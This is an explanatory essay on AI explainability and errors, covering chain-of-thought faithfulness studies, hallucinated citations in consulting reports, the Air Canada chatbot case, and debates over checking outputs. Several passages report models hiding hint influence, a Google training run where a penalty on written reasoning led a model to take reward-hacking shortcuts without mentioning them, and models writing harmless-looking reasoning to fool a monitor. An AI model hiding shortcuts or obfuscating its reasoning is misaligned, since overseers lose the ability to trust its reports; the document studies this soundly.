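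DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the model itself may have changed. In a third study, Chua and Evans measured 59% for the same model. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends as much on the experiment as on the model, and "75% faithful" does not mean that a given explanation has a 75% chance of being true. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarises, found that the type of hint had an even larger effect. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

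Young also used a rough keyword count to compare the chain of thought with the final answer. The hint was mentioned in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answer in only 28.6%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. That reading seems too strong, since the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Still, a retailer that sees only the finished reply has much less evidence of how the model reached it than one that can also read the reasoning.

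### Does an unmentioned hint prove the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short text must leave out most of a huge calculation, so it can omit the hint and still describe other things that affected the answer. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. When they replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint type, so the text had some effect on the answers. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, the retailer's customer might sound hopeful, so the model writes that the shop is generous, and this leads it to answer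 "60". The word "generous" would then be a cause of the error, although the chain of thought would not mention the customer's tone.

Their other main result is less persuasive. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples. They take this as evidence that the model could report the influence and usually left it out for brevity. But the chance of at least one mention rises with every extra sample, and with 16 samples it would reach about 89% even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference for hints in tags or visual marks. A business normally gets one chain of thought with each reply, so the rate for a single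 sample matters most.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness a danger. Whether an omission counts as unfaithful or merely incomplete matters less to the retailer than to researchers. In either case, if the chain of thought omits the customer's tone, the employee who reads it will not think of changing how the prompt deals with hopeful customers.

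The experiment could also make models look worse than they are. A model sometimes switches answers by chance, and if it lands on the hinted option, the switch is wrongly counted as a hidden influence.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers who dislike what a model writes in its chain of thought could train it to write something else. Google did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to get a high score in training without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

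A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training reinforces whichever raises the score. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

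If the 26% reflects a real rise in the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. This was one small run, but Barez and colleagues cite similar results from earlier experiments by Baker and others. When the reward depended on a monitor that read the reasoning, models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

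### What written reasoning is still good for

Baker and others also found that chains of thought can expose reward hacking in realistic training, and many researchers who doubt that written reasoning is a full explanation still want to keep it for this purpose. Even an incomplete account of the calculation is useful for monitoring if it reveals misconduct often enough to be worth reading. This is more likely on hard problems, where a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps. Barez and colleagues accept both arguments and recommend continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring and communication.

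Ordinary mistakes can show up in the same way. The retailer could search its model's chains of thought for any return window other than 30 days and find the sentence "The shop accepts returns within 60 days." Because that contradicts the policy, it is worth investigating even if it didn't affect the draft. A clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence that the reply is correct. By the end of Google's run, more than a third of the shortcuts went unmentioned in the reasoning, and the retailer's model could likewise write "30 days" in its reasoning and "60 days" in its reply.

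Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 that involved chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 14 out of 35.

People also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, so this standard may seem unfair. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters we can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, while people often use a model's chain of thought without any such check. The retailer can compare the reply with its own written policy, which does not require a theory of how the model thinks.

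### Measuring the influence of the prompt

A business can also measure which parts of the prompt affected the output, without relying on what the model writes about itself. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) includes this approach, called feature attribution, among the ways to explain a single output. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, extend the simple test of changing "six weeks" to "two weeks" and running the message again.

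LIME makes many copies of the prompt, each with random words removed, and records how likely the model is to produce "60" for each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts this likelihood by adding up a score for each remaining word. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. A word with a high score made "60" more likely, at least for prompts similar to this one.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players. Here the players are the words or phrases of the prompt, and the payoff is the probability of "60". If v(S) is that probability when the prompt contains only the phrases in the set S, the score of phrase i is

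φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of phrases and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out phrase i. In words, it is the average amount that the phrase adds to the probability, over all the orders in which one could put the phrases into the prompt.

Because SHAP averages over the orders, it can handle a case that the simple test can't, where either of two phrases is enough to cause the error. Suppose the probability of "60" is 10% when the message contains neither "six weeks" nor "is it too late", and 70% when it contains either or both. Each phrase raises the probability by 60 percentage points when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second. SHAP therefore gives each phrase a score of 30, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 60 points.

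Removing words or phrases from a prompt with two phrases gives only four versions to try, but a prompt with 300 words has 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Software therefore tries a small random sample and estimates the scores, which vary somewhat from sample to sample. In a long prompt, many words may each have an influence smaller than the error in the estimates, so the list of "most important" words can change from one run to the next. Removing words at random also produces garbled text unlike anything a customer would send, and the model may react to the garbling rather than to the missing word.

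Long outputs are also harder to explain, because the words that made "60" likely may not be the ones that shaped the rest of the reply. Scoring whole sentences makes the results steadier, but the retailer might learn only that the customer's second sentence mattered. If the developer's interface does not supply probabilities, the retailer would have to estimate each one by running the same version repeatedly. With 1,000 versions and 20 runs of each, explaining one reply would take 20,000 runs, twice as many as the retailer needs for a month of customer messages.

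## Errors in AI-generated business content

The retailer may never learn why its model wrote "60", but anyone who compares the draft with the policy can see that the figure is wrong. Other errors in business text are harder to spot and need different kinds of checks.

### Five kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example at the retailer | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A product page cites a durability study that does not exist | Search for the study |
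| Wrong figure | A summary reports 412 late parcels when the log has 142 | Compare the number with the log |
| Unsupported claim | A product page cites a real study that tested a different boot | Read the study |
| Omission | A reply gives the 30-day limit but not the rule that sale items are excluded | Know the whole policy and judge what matters to this customer |
| Unauthorised promise | A reply offers returns within 60 days | Compare the offer with the policy |

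These kinds of error overlap. For example, the 60-day draft contains a wrong figure that is also a promise the shop never made. Hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source, covers every kind except omission. A summary can leave out the one fact that matters even if every sentence in it is true, so someone who checks it sentence by sentence will miss the omission.

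A careful reader can catch some wrong figures without checking any sources, because the figures contradict each other. In May 2026, EY Canada, part of one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting networks, recalled a report on loyalty schemes. According to AB magazine, the report's summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, with 30% to 50% of them unused. A few pages later, the report valued the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion.

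### Deloitte's reports for two governments

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, another Big Four firm, to review the computer system behind its rules for cutting off welfare payments. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Christopher Rudge, an academic, noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, with a book he had never heard of.

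A journalist then sent the department a list of errors, which deputy secretary Rishniw forwarded to Deloitte the same day in *Urgent response requested* (2025). Crawford had confirmed that two of the books cited under her name did not exist, and an article attributed to another academic could not be found either. The report also cited a real article by a third academic, Terry Carney, but gave it the wrong title and used it to support a point about modular software design. According to the journalist, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare, so correcting the title alone would not have fixed the footnote.

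In a letter that the Department of Finance later released (*Deloitte Letter*, 2025), Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had produced the faulty citations. Staff had given the tools a full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the required style. Staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case, and that summary also contained errors.

Deloitte's accounts of its own checking are not easy to reconcile. In the September letter, it said staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an October letter to the department (Deloitte, 2025), its chief executive apologised and accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The two accounts could both be true if somebody read the citations but skipped steps the firm normally requires.

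The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but not for these two tasks. Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11 because of the errors and because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid it. According to the Australian Greens party's press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), officials told a Senate hearing that the contract was worth A$440,000, so the refund was about 22% of the contract's value.

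The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version in October. Staff had prepared its citations by hand, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. But the department replaced it with another corrected version in February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

The second report was a 526-page health service staffing plan, for which the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly C$1.6 million. In November 2025, The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited papers that did not exist, some attributed to real researchers. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes one of these researchers, Gail Tomblin Murphy, who had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. The owner of a respiratory therapy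 journal confirmed that the journal had never published another of the cited papers, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

Deloitte Canada replied that staff had used AI only to support "a small number of research citations", not to write the report. It accepted full responsibility for its work but did not answer questions about a refund. An accounting watchdog took up a complaint (The Independent, *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*), but by August 2026 it had concluded that it could not investigate (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*).

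Deloitte maintained in both countries that the corrections did not change its findings. That is plausible for the Australian analysis of computer code, which does not depend on books about administrative law. It is harder to accept where a citation was the evidence for a claim. The Canadian report cited the missing paper for a finding that respiratory therapists had reported more stress during the pandemic. Without the paper, that claim needs another source or must be removed.

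### Confirmed errors and inferred causes at KPMG and PwC

Deloitte admitted using AI. For the other two cases, most of the evidence comes from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations. Outside sources have confirmed some of its findings, but others are inferences about how the errors arose.

KPMG International published a report in October 2025 on companies' use of "agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations and judged only five accurate. It also compared 33 of the sources with the claims they were meant to support, leaving out the 12 citations too vague to trace. The following counts combine its two lists.

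| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source exists as cited (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

GPTZero counts a citation as a hallucination if, for example, it has a false title and author, even when it is clearly based on a real source. Six of the 16 "hallucinations" led to sources that supported the claim, but only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported it. A business that checked only whether each source existed would have passed four citations that did not fully support the text. In one of the other cases, the report described a Dutch telecoms company's AI agents, but the "agents" in the source were human employees.

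Four of the organisations described in a KPMG report disputed its claims about them when the Financial Times asked, according to International Accounting Bulletin. The bank UBS called the claims about its AI agents "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways said those about its own agents were "not accurate". Transport for London said the description of it was misleading. NHS Greater Manchester, a health authority, said the claims did not really match the press release they seemed to be based on. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began to review how it had been produced.

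These replies establish that the report was wrong, but not how the errors occurred. GPTZero believes that an AI research tool supplied the case studies and suspects that nobody at KPMG checked them. Its evidence is errors that recur throughout the list, such as paraphrased titles and topics given as authors, which a person would be unlikely to make so consistently. The argument is reasonable, but GPTZero profits if readers accept it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the AI system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed.

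In July 2026 GPTZero examined four reports from PwC's Middle East firm. The PwC instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* says one report cited an article on air quality in Riyadh that does not appear in the journal named. Another report said China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but its source gave 3.58 million. GPTZero suggests the larger number came from a count of electric cars sold. The Financial Times verified GPTZero's research, and PwC Middle East replied that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", as International Accounting Bulletin reported.

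GPTZero's most serious allegation is less certain. One of the reports claimed that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia used a PwC system called Citizen Pulse. GPTZero found no mention of it in the cited sources and concluded that PwC had apparently invented the product and the customers. The sources clearly do not support the claim, but the product may exist, as GPTZero itself found traces of PwC surveys in Australia under the same name.

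It also put the chance that AI had written that entire report at 84%. Fortune (2026) notes that critics have often faulted such software for flagging text that people wrote. Readers can repeat a search for a missing article, but they can't check the 84% figure in a comparable way. A footnote in another of the reports had a web address containing "chatgpt.com", which suggests that somebody found the link with ChatGPT but not that ChatGPT wrote the surrounding text. The Decoder questioned whether the errors were really an AI problem, since academics also cite sources that don't support their claims.

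False claims can spread after publication. GPTZero showed that popular chatbots repeated claims from the KPMG and PwC reports. A business that asks a chatbot for market research could therefore receive another firm's error, attributed to a respected source.

### How often models make such errors

These cases were discovered because a reader recognised a name or a company went looking for errors, so they don't show how common such errors are. Benchmarks measure error rates directly, but their results differ greatly.

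Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, gives models articles to summarise using only the facts in the text. A smaller model trained for the purpose checks each summary for claims that the article does not support. On Vectara's original set of about 1,000 short documents, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an error rate of 1.4%. In November 2025 Vectara introduced a harder set of about 7,700 articles, many of them much longer and from fields such as law and medicine. GPT-5's error rate on this set was above 10%. In 10,000 replies, the first rate would mean about 140 faulty ones and the second more than 1,000.

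Other tests give the model no document. *AA-Omniscience*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced in the same month, asks 6,000 factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered just over half of them correctly but had a "hallucination rate" of 88%. The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers came to about 41% of all the questions.

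Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the figures are not a guide to current error rates, but they show how much measured error rates depend on the design of the test. A model has more details to confuse in a long document than in a short one, and a model working from memory has no source text to check its answer against. The rate also depends on whether the test counts false claims or reports containing them, so two developers could truthfully advertise different rates for the same model. If each claim in a report has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a report with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.99²⁰).

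The scorer also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 2% of error-free summaries, even a perfect model will appear to have a 2% error rate. Both tests look for false or unsupported statements, so a summary that leaves out the most important fact can still pass Vectara's test.

As in Vectara's task, the retailer's model has a document to work from, but the policy is short and customers' messages are often muddled or hopeful. The retailer cannot predict from either benchmark how many of its own replies will be wrong.

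### Why models guess

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the best-known general explanation of hallucination, attributes it partly to the statistics of training and partly to how developers grade their models.

The argument about training starts from a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. A model that generated only true statements could also do this, because it would give every false statement a probability of zero. If a model can't tell them apart, it will therefore also generate false ones. Suppose researchers mix equal numbers of true statements and plausible errors, sort them by the probability that the model gives each one, and find that a share e ends up on the wrong side. The share of false statements that the model generates is then at least

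2e − c,

where c is a correction that is small if there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well matched to its training data. If 10% end up on the wrong side, about 20% or more of what the model generates on the subject will be false.

Telling true statements from false ones is hardest for a model when the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but no rule predicts a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Details of obscure academic papers probably pose the same problem, because a model can easily learn the format of a citation but can't work out the page number from it.

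Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They typically give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

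They propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a model that is right with probability p can expect

p − 3(1 − p)

points from a guess. This is positive only if p is above 75%, so a less confident model does better to decline.

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the older model higher, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

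This explains fairly well why a tool might invent a citation. Deloitte's staff asked for complete citations, and a plausible title completes a citation better than a gap does. Crawford has published a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* and blog posts with titles close to the invented ones, so the tool may have blended them, though nobody has shown that it did. The theory predicts that models will sometimes invent sources when they lack a fact, but it doesn't identify what led to this particular title.

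The theory fits the retailer's error less well. The policy was in the prompt, so the model had the return window. Kalai and colleagues discuss other causes, such as models too limited for the task and prompts unlike the training data, but the retailer cannot tell which of them, if any, produced "60". A developer could use the theory to change how it trains and tests models, and might reduce errors of this kind across millions of replies, but the retailer would still be unable to explain this one.

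### Who answers for a false statement

A customer who relies on a false promise may be able to make the firm pay for it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after the death of a grandmother. The airline's chatbot said Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website stating that the reduction did not apply to past bookings, according to the law firm Lerners. Moffatt did not read that page, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

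In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline. Moffatt had claimed C$880. The airline argued, among other things, that Moffatt had not followed the correct procedure. According to Law360, the tribunal said the airline's defence amounted to treating its chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

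The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that a firm carelessly gave false information to someone who reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that Air Canada owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The airline was still liable even though another page on its website was correct, because customers need not check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today.

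The decision has limited legal weight. It came from a tribunal that handles small disputes, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT appeared. But the facts are uncomfortably close to the retailer's situation. If the retailer sends the 60-day reply and the customer pays to post the boots back, a link to the correct policy may not be much of a defence.

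The consequences of the consulting reports differed because the firms had different relationships with the people who relied on them. Australia had a contract with Deloitte and could demand money back when the work fell short. KPMG and PwC published their reports as marketing, so there was no client to refund, and the known consequences were a withdrawal and some corrections. A reader who made a bad investment because of one of those reports would probably have a weaker legal claim than Moffatt, who had bought a ticket from the company that gave the advice.

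Moffatt did not have to show why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. The case depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. A firm can take that care without being able to explain how its software works.

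## Whether a missing explanation is a good reason to check outputs

The tribunal that heard Moffatt's case asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, not whether it understood its chatbot. Yet many people treat the missing explanation as the very reason why someone should check what a model writes. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can explain how the model produced this output.
2. So nobody can predict which inputs will make it fail.
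3. Failures are costly.
4. A person who reads an output can recognise a failure.
5. So a person should check each output before the business uses it.

### How well the steps hold up

Most AI outputs have no known explanation, although researchers have traced the causes of a few. People can still predict some failures. For example, a retailer might count its model's errors and find that the model gets the return window wrong in 8% of replies to customers who ask "is it too late?", and in 0.1% of all others. It could then send every "too late" message to a careful reader without knowing the cause of the errors. But it could not predict how the model would handle a kind of message whose errors it had never counted.

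Whether failures do serious harm and whether readers can recognise them are empirical questions, and the answers vary from task to task. A wrong return window may cost someone the price of a pair of boots, while a clumsy greeting does almost no harm. A reader with the policy at hand can see that "60 days" is wrong, but has to look up a citation to discover that it was invented. Some of the evidence on how often reviewers catch errors in practice is discouraging.

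A rough calculation shows how these facts combine. Let e be the share of replies that are wrong, d the share of wrong replies that a reader catches, C the cost of one wrong reply and k the cost of reading one reply. Reading every reply pays for itself if

e × d × C > k.

Suppose 2% of replies are wrong, a reader catches half of them, and each one that gets through costs $60. Reading saves an average of 60 cents per reply. If it takes a minute of an employee's time, at 50 cents a minute, the check is just worth it. If only 1% of replies are wrong, the check saves 30 cents per reply, which is less than it costs.

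The formula has no term for how well anyone understands the model, but that understanding affects how sure the retailer can be of e. The retailer cannot work out e from the model's internals, as it could from a template's code, and past replies are an uncertain guide to next month's. The missing explanation therefore removes one good reason for skipping the check. It does not justify the check by itself, and a system that everyone understood would still need checking if it was known to fail 5% of the time.

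The argument's further conclusion, that a *person* should check, does not follow from its premises, which support a check by whatever can recognise the failure most easily. A short program can compare the number of days in a draft with the number in the policy, but it probably takes a person to notice that a cheerful reply is going to a widow who wants to return her late husband's boots.

### Replacing the black box

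The five steps assume that the business will use a black box. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that using one is often a mistake. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough for people to follow.

One of her examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in the data. On records from Broward County in Florida, the model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that needs more than 130 facts about each person. Entering that many facts can also introduce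 errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a simpler model need not be less accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as age or income. In an interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she explains that such data are often too noisy to support a complicated model, and that she and her collaborators have proved that simple models will then do as well under very general conditions. According to a summary by INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, she added in a 2026 conference keynote that many different models often fit the same data equally well, which means an organisation can choose a readable one.

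She changed her own view while working on New York's power grid, where a black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and the corrected models were more accurate than the black boxes.

Rudin does not accept a separate explanation as a substitute. An explanation that always matched the black box would be a readable model and could replace it. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, users cannot tell when to believe it. Even an explanation that predicts the same results can give the wrong cause. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

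She is right that a defendant should not have to rely on an explanation that is wrong 10% of the time. But an engineer who can test an explanation may find it very useful even if it is only roughly right. The tool that Anthropic's developers used to find the faulty data behind the replies in Russian often made specific claims that were false. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves, make more accurate joint decisions with it and justify what they decide.

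Rudin has suggested a law against black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, reports the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's view that lawmakers could impose such a rule, and that the obstacle is commercial, since nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they can apply in their heads.

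Neither version helps with open-ended text, because nobody has a readable model that can write a tactful customer email. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen note that simple, understandable models are hard to build for unstructured data such as text or images. Rudin told AIhub that researchers have "no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because they don't know what interpretability would mean for such models. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, and also where a person can verify or correct the output, as when someone fixes the outlines that software has drawn around organs in a medical scan. A leading critic of black boxes would therefore also rely on checking for drafts of customer emails.

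The retailer can still follow her advice for part of the job. Whether a customer may return the boots depends on the delivery date, today's date and whether the boots were in a sale, which are all structured data. A few lines of ordinary code can work out that 42 days is more than 30 and give the model the answer. The model might still write something else, but the retailer would have a correct decision to check each draft against.

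### Trusting what has been tested

Other writers think the demand for explanations is misplaced, because people have always relied on things they cannot explain. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, credit the philosopher Alex John London, among others, with the point that human decision-makers raise similar problems.

London's evidence comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Explanations have also misled doctors badly. For years surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, because a plausible theory predicted that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when people understand the causes poorly, careful tests of the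 results deserve more trust than any explanation, and that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

This defence of black boxes applies only to the task on which a model was tested. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Critics took the case as a warning against opaque models. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care. It would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needs that care, which is a different task and requires a different test.

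That is a good reply, but somebody has to think of the test. A hospital that never looked at asthma patients separately could approve the network because its average accuracy was excellent. With a readable model, a doctor could have seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk and asked why. Similarly, the retailer can learn little from a month of correct replies about refunds about how the model will answer questions about warranties.

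In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a black box problem to solve. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions. They can often pursue that goal directly. For example, an employer worried about discrimination can give a model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results.

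Krishnan also separates the cause of an answer from its justification. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes a comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description could be accurate and still give no reason to believe the answer. Likewise, a complete account of how the retailer's model arrived at "60" would not make 60 the right number of days. Krishnan does not claim a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. An account of the causes has other uses, but it is a poor test of whether an output is correct.

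A more moderate view is that a missing explanation matters when it causes problems in practice. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients, or for doctors to make good decisions with it. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. On this view, a retailer that sends AI-written replies automatically has more reason to worry about opacity than one whose staff read them first.

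### Human experts are opaque too

An employee who wrote "60 days" could not fully explain the error either. She might say she had misread the policy, and that could be true or just a plausible story. London points out that doctors also make judgements by processes nobody else can inspect, whereas researchers can readily measure a computer system's accuracy and improve it step by step. If the retailer lets its staff answer customers without anyone else checking the answers, why should it hold a model with the same error rate to a higher standard?

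Defenders of the double standard can appeal to track record. A manager has seen an employee's work for years, and knows from experience with other people that mistakes are more likely on Friday afternoons and less likely after a warning. Language models' mistakes are less familiar, and a model that handles long legal questions well may get a simple date wrong. This advantage shrinks as the retailer gathers evidence about the model. At 10,000 replies a month, it will soon have more examples of the model's work than of any employee's. But if the developer replaces the model with a new version, part of that record no longer applies.

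Another reply is that a model can't be held accountable the way an employee can. Employees have a reason to be careful because the retailer can retrain, discipline or dismiss them if they aren't, and a model has no comparable incentive. Rudin similarly complains that a prisoner may serve years too long because of a mistake in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score is unaffected. For a business, this is a reason to make a named person responsible for the model's replies, but that person doesn't have to read all of them. Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's answers whether or not anyone had checked them.

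The most persuasive reply concerns errors repeated at scale.

 

Suppose 20 employees each write 500 replies a month, and each has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a new rule and getting every reply wrong. On average, 500 of the 10,000 replies will be wrong. If one model writes all the replies and has the same 5% chance of getting every one wrong, the average is still 500. But the model has a 1 in 20 chance of misinforming all 10,000 customers, while the chance that all 20 employees misunderstand the rule is practically zero.

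Repeated errors are also easier to find. If one of the 20 employees has misunderstood the rule, a manager who reads 20 random replies has about a 64% chance of seeing a wrong one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the model gets the rule wrong every time, the manager will see the error in the first reply they read. Scale is therefore a strong reason to check some of a model's output early and often, but a weaker reason to read every reply.

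### Waiting for better interpretability

All of this assumes that explanations will stay scarce. Amodei argued in 2025 that developers should hurry to make them available, because many of the risks of AI come from ignorance of how models work. Developers cannot rule out behaviour that they cannot predict, and they can find the tricks that get past a model's safeguards only one at a time. If they could look inside the model, they might block such tricks systematically and set limits on the range of possible errors. Some businesses avoid AI for high-stakes work because a few mistakes could do great harm and nobody can set those limits.

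Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal most of a model's faults before release, and expected it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In support, Amodei described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, though the teams knew there was a fault to find. With 2027 only weeks away, the available tools still give partial explanations that users have to test by other means.

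Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He agrees that a deceptive model could behave well whenever someone tests it, but he argues that looking inside the model may have problems just as serious, because the tools make errors and may miss what matters. He doubts that any method can give great confidence about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations.

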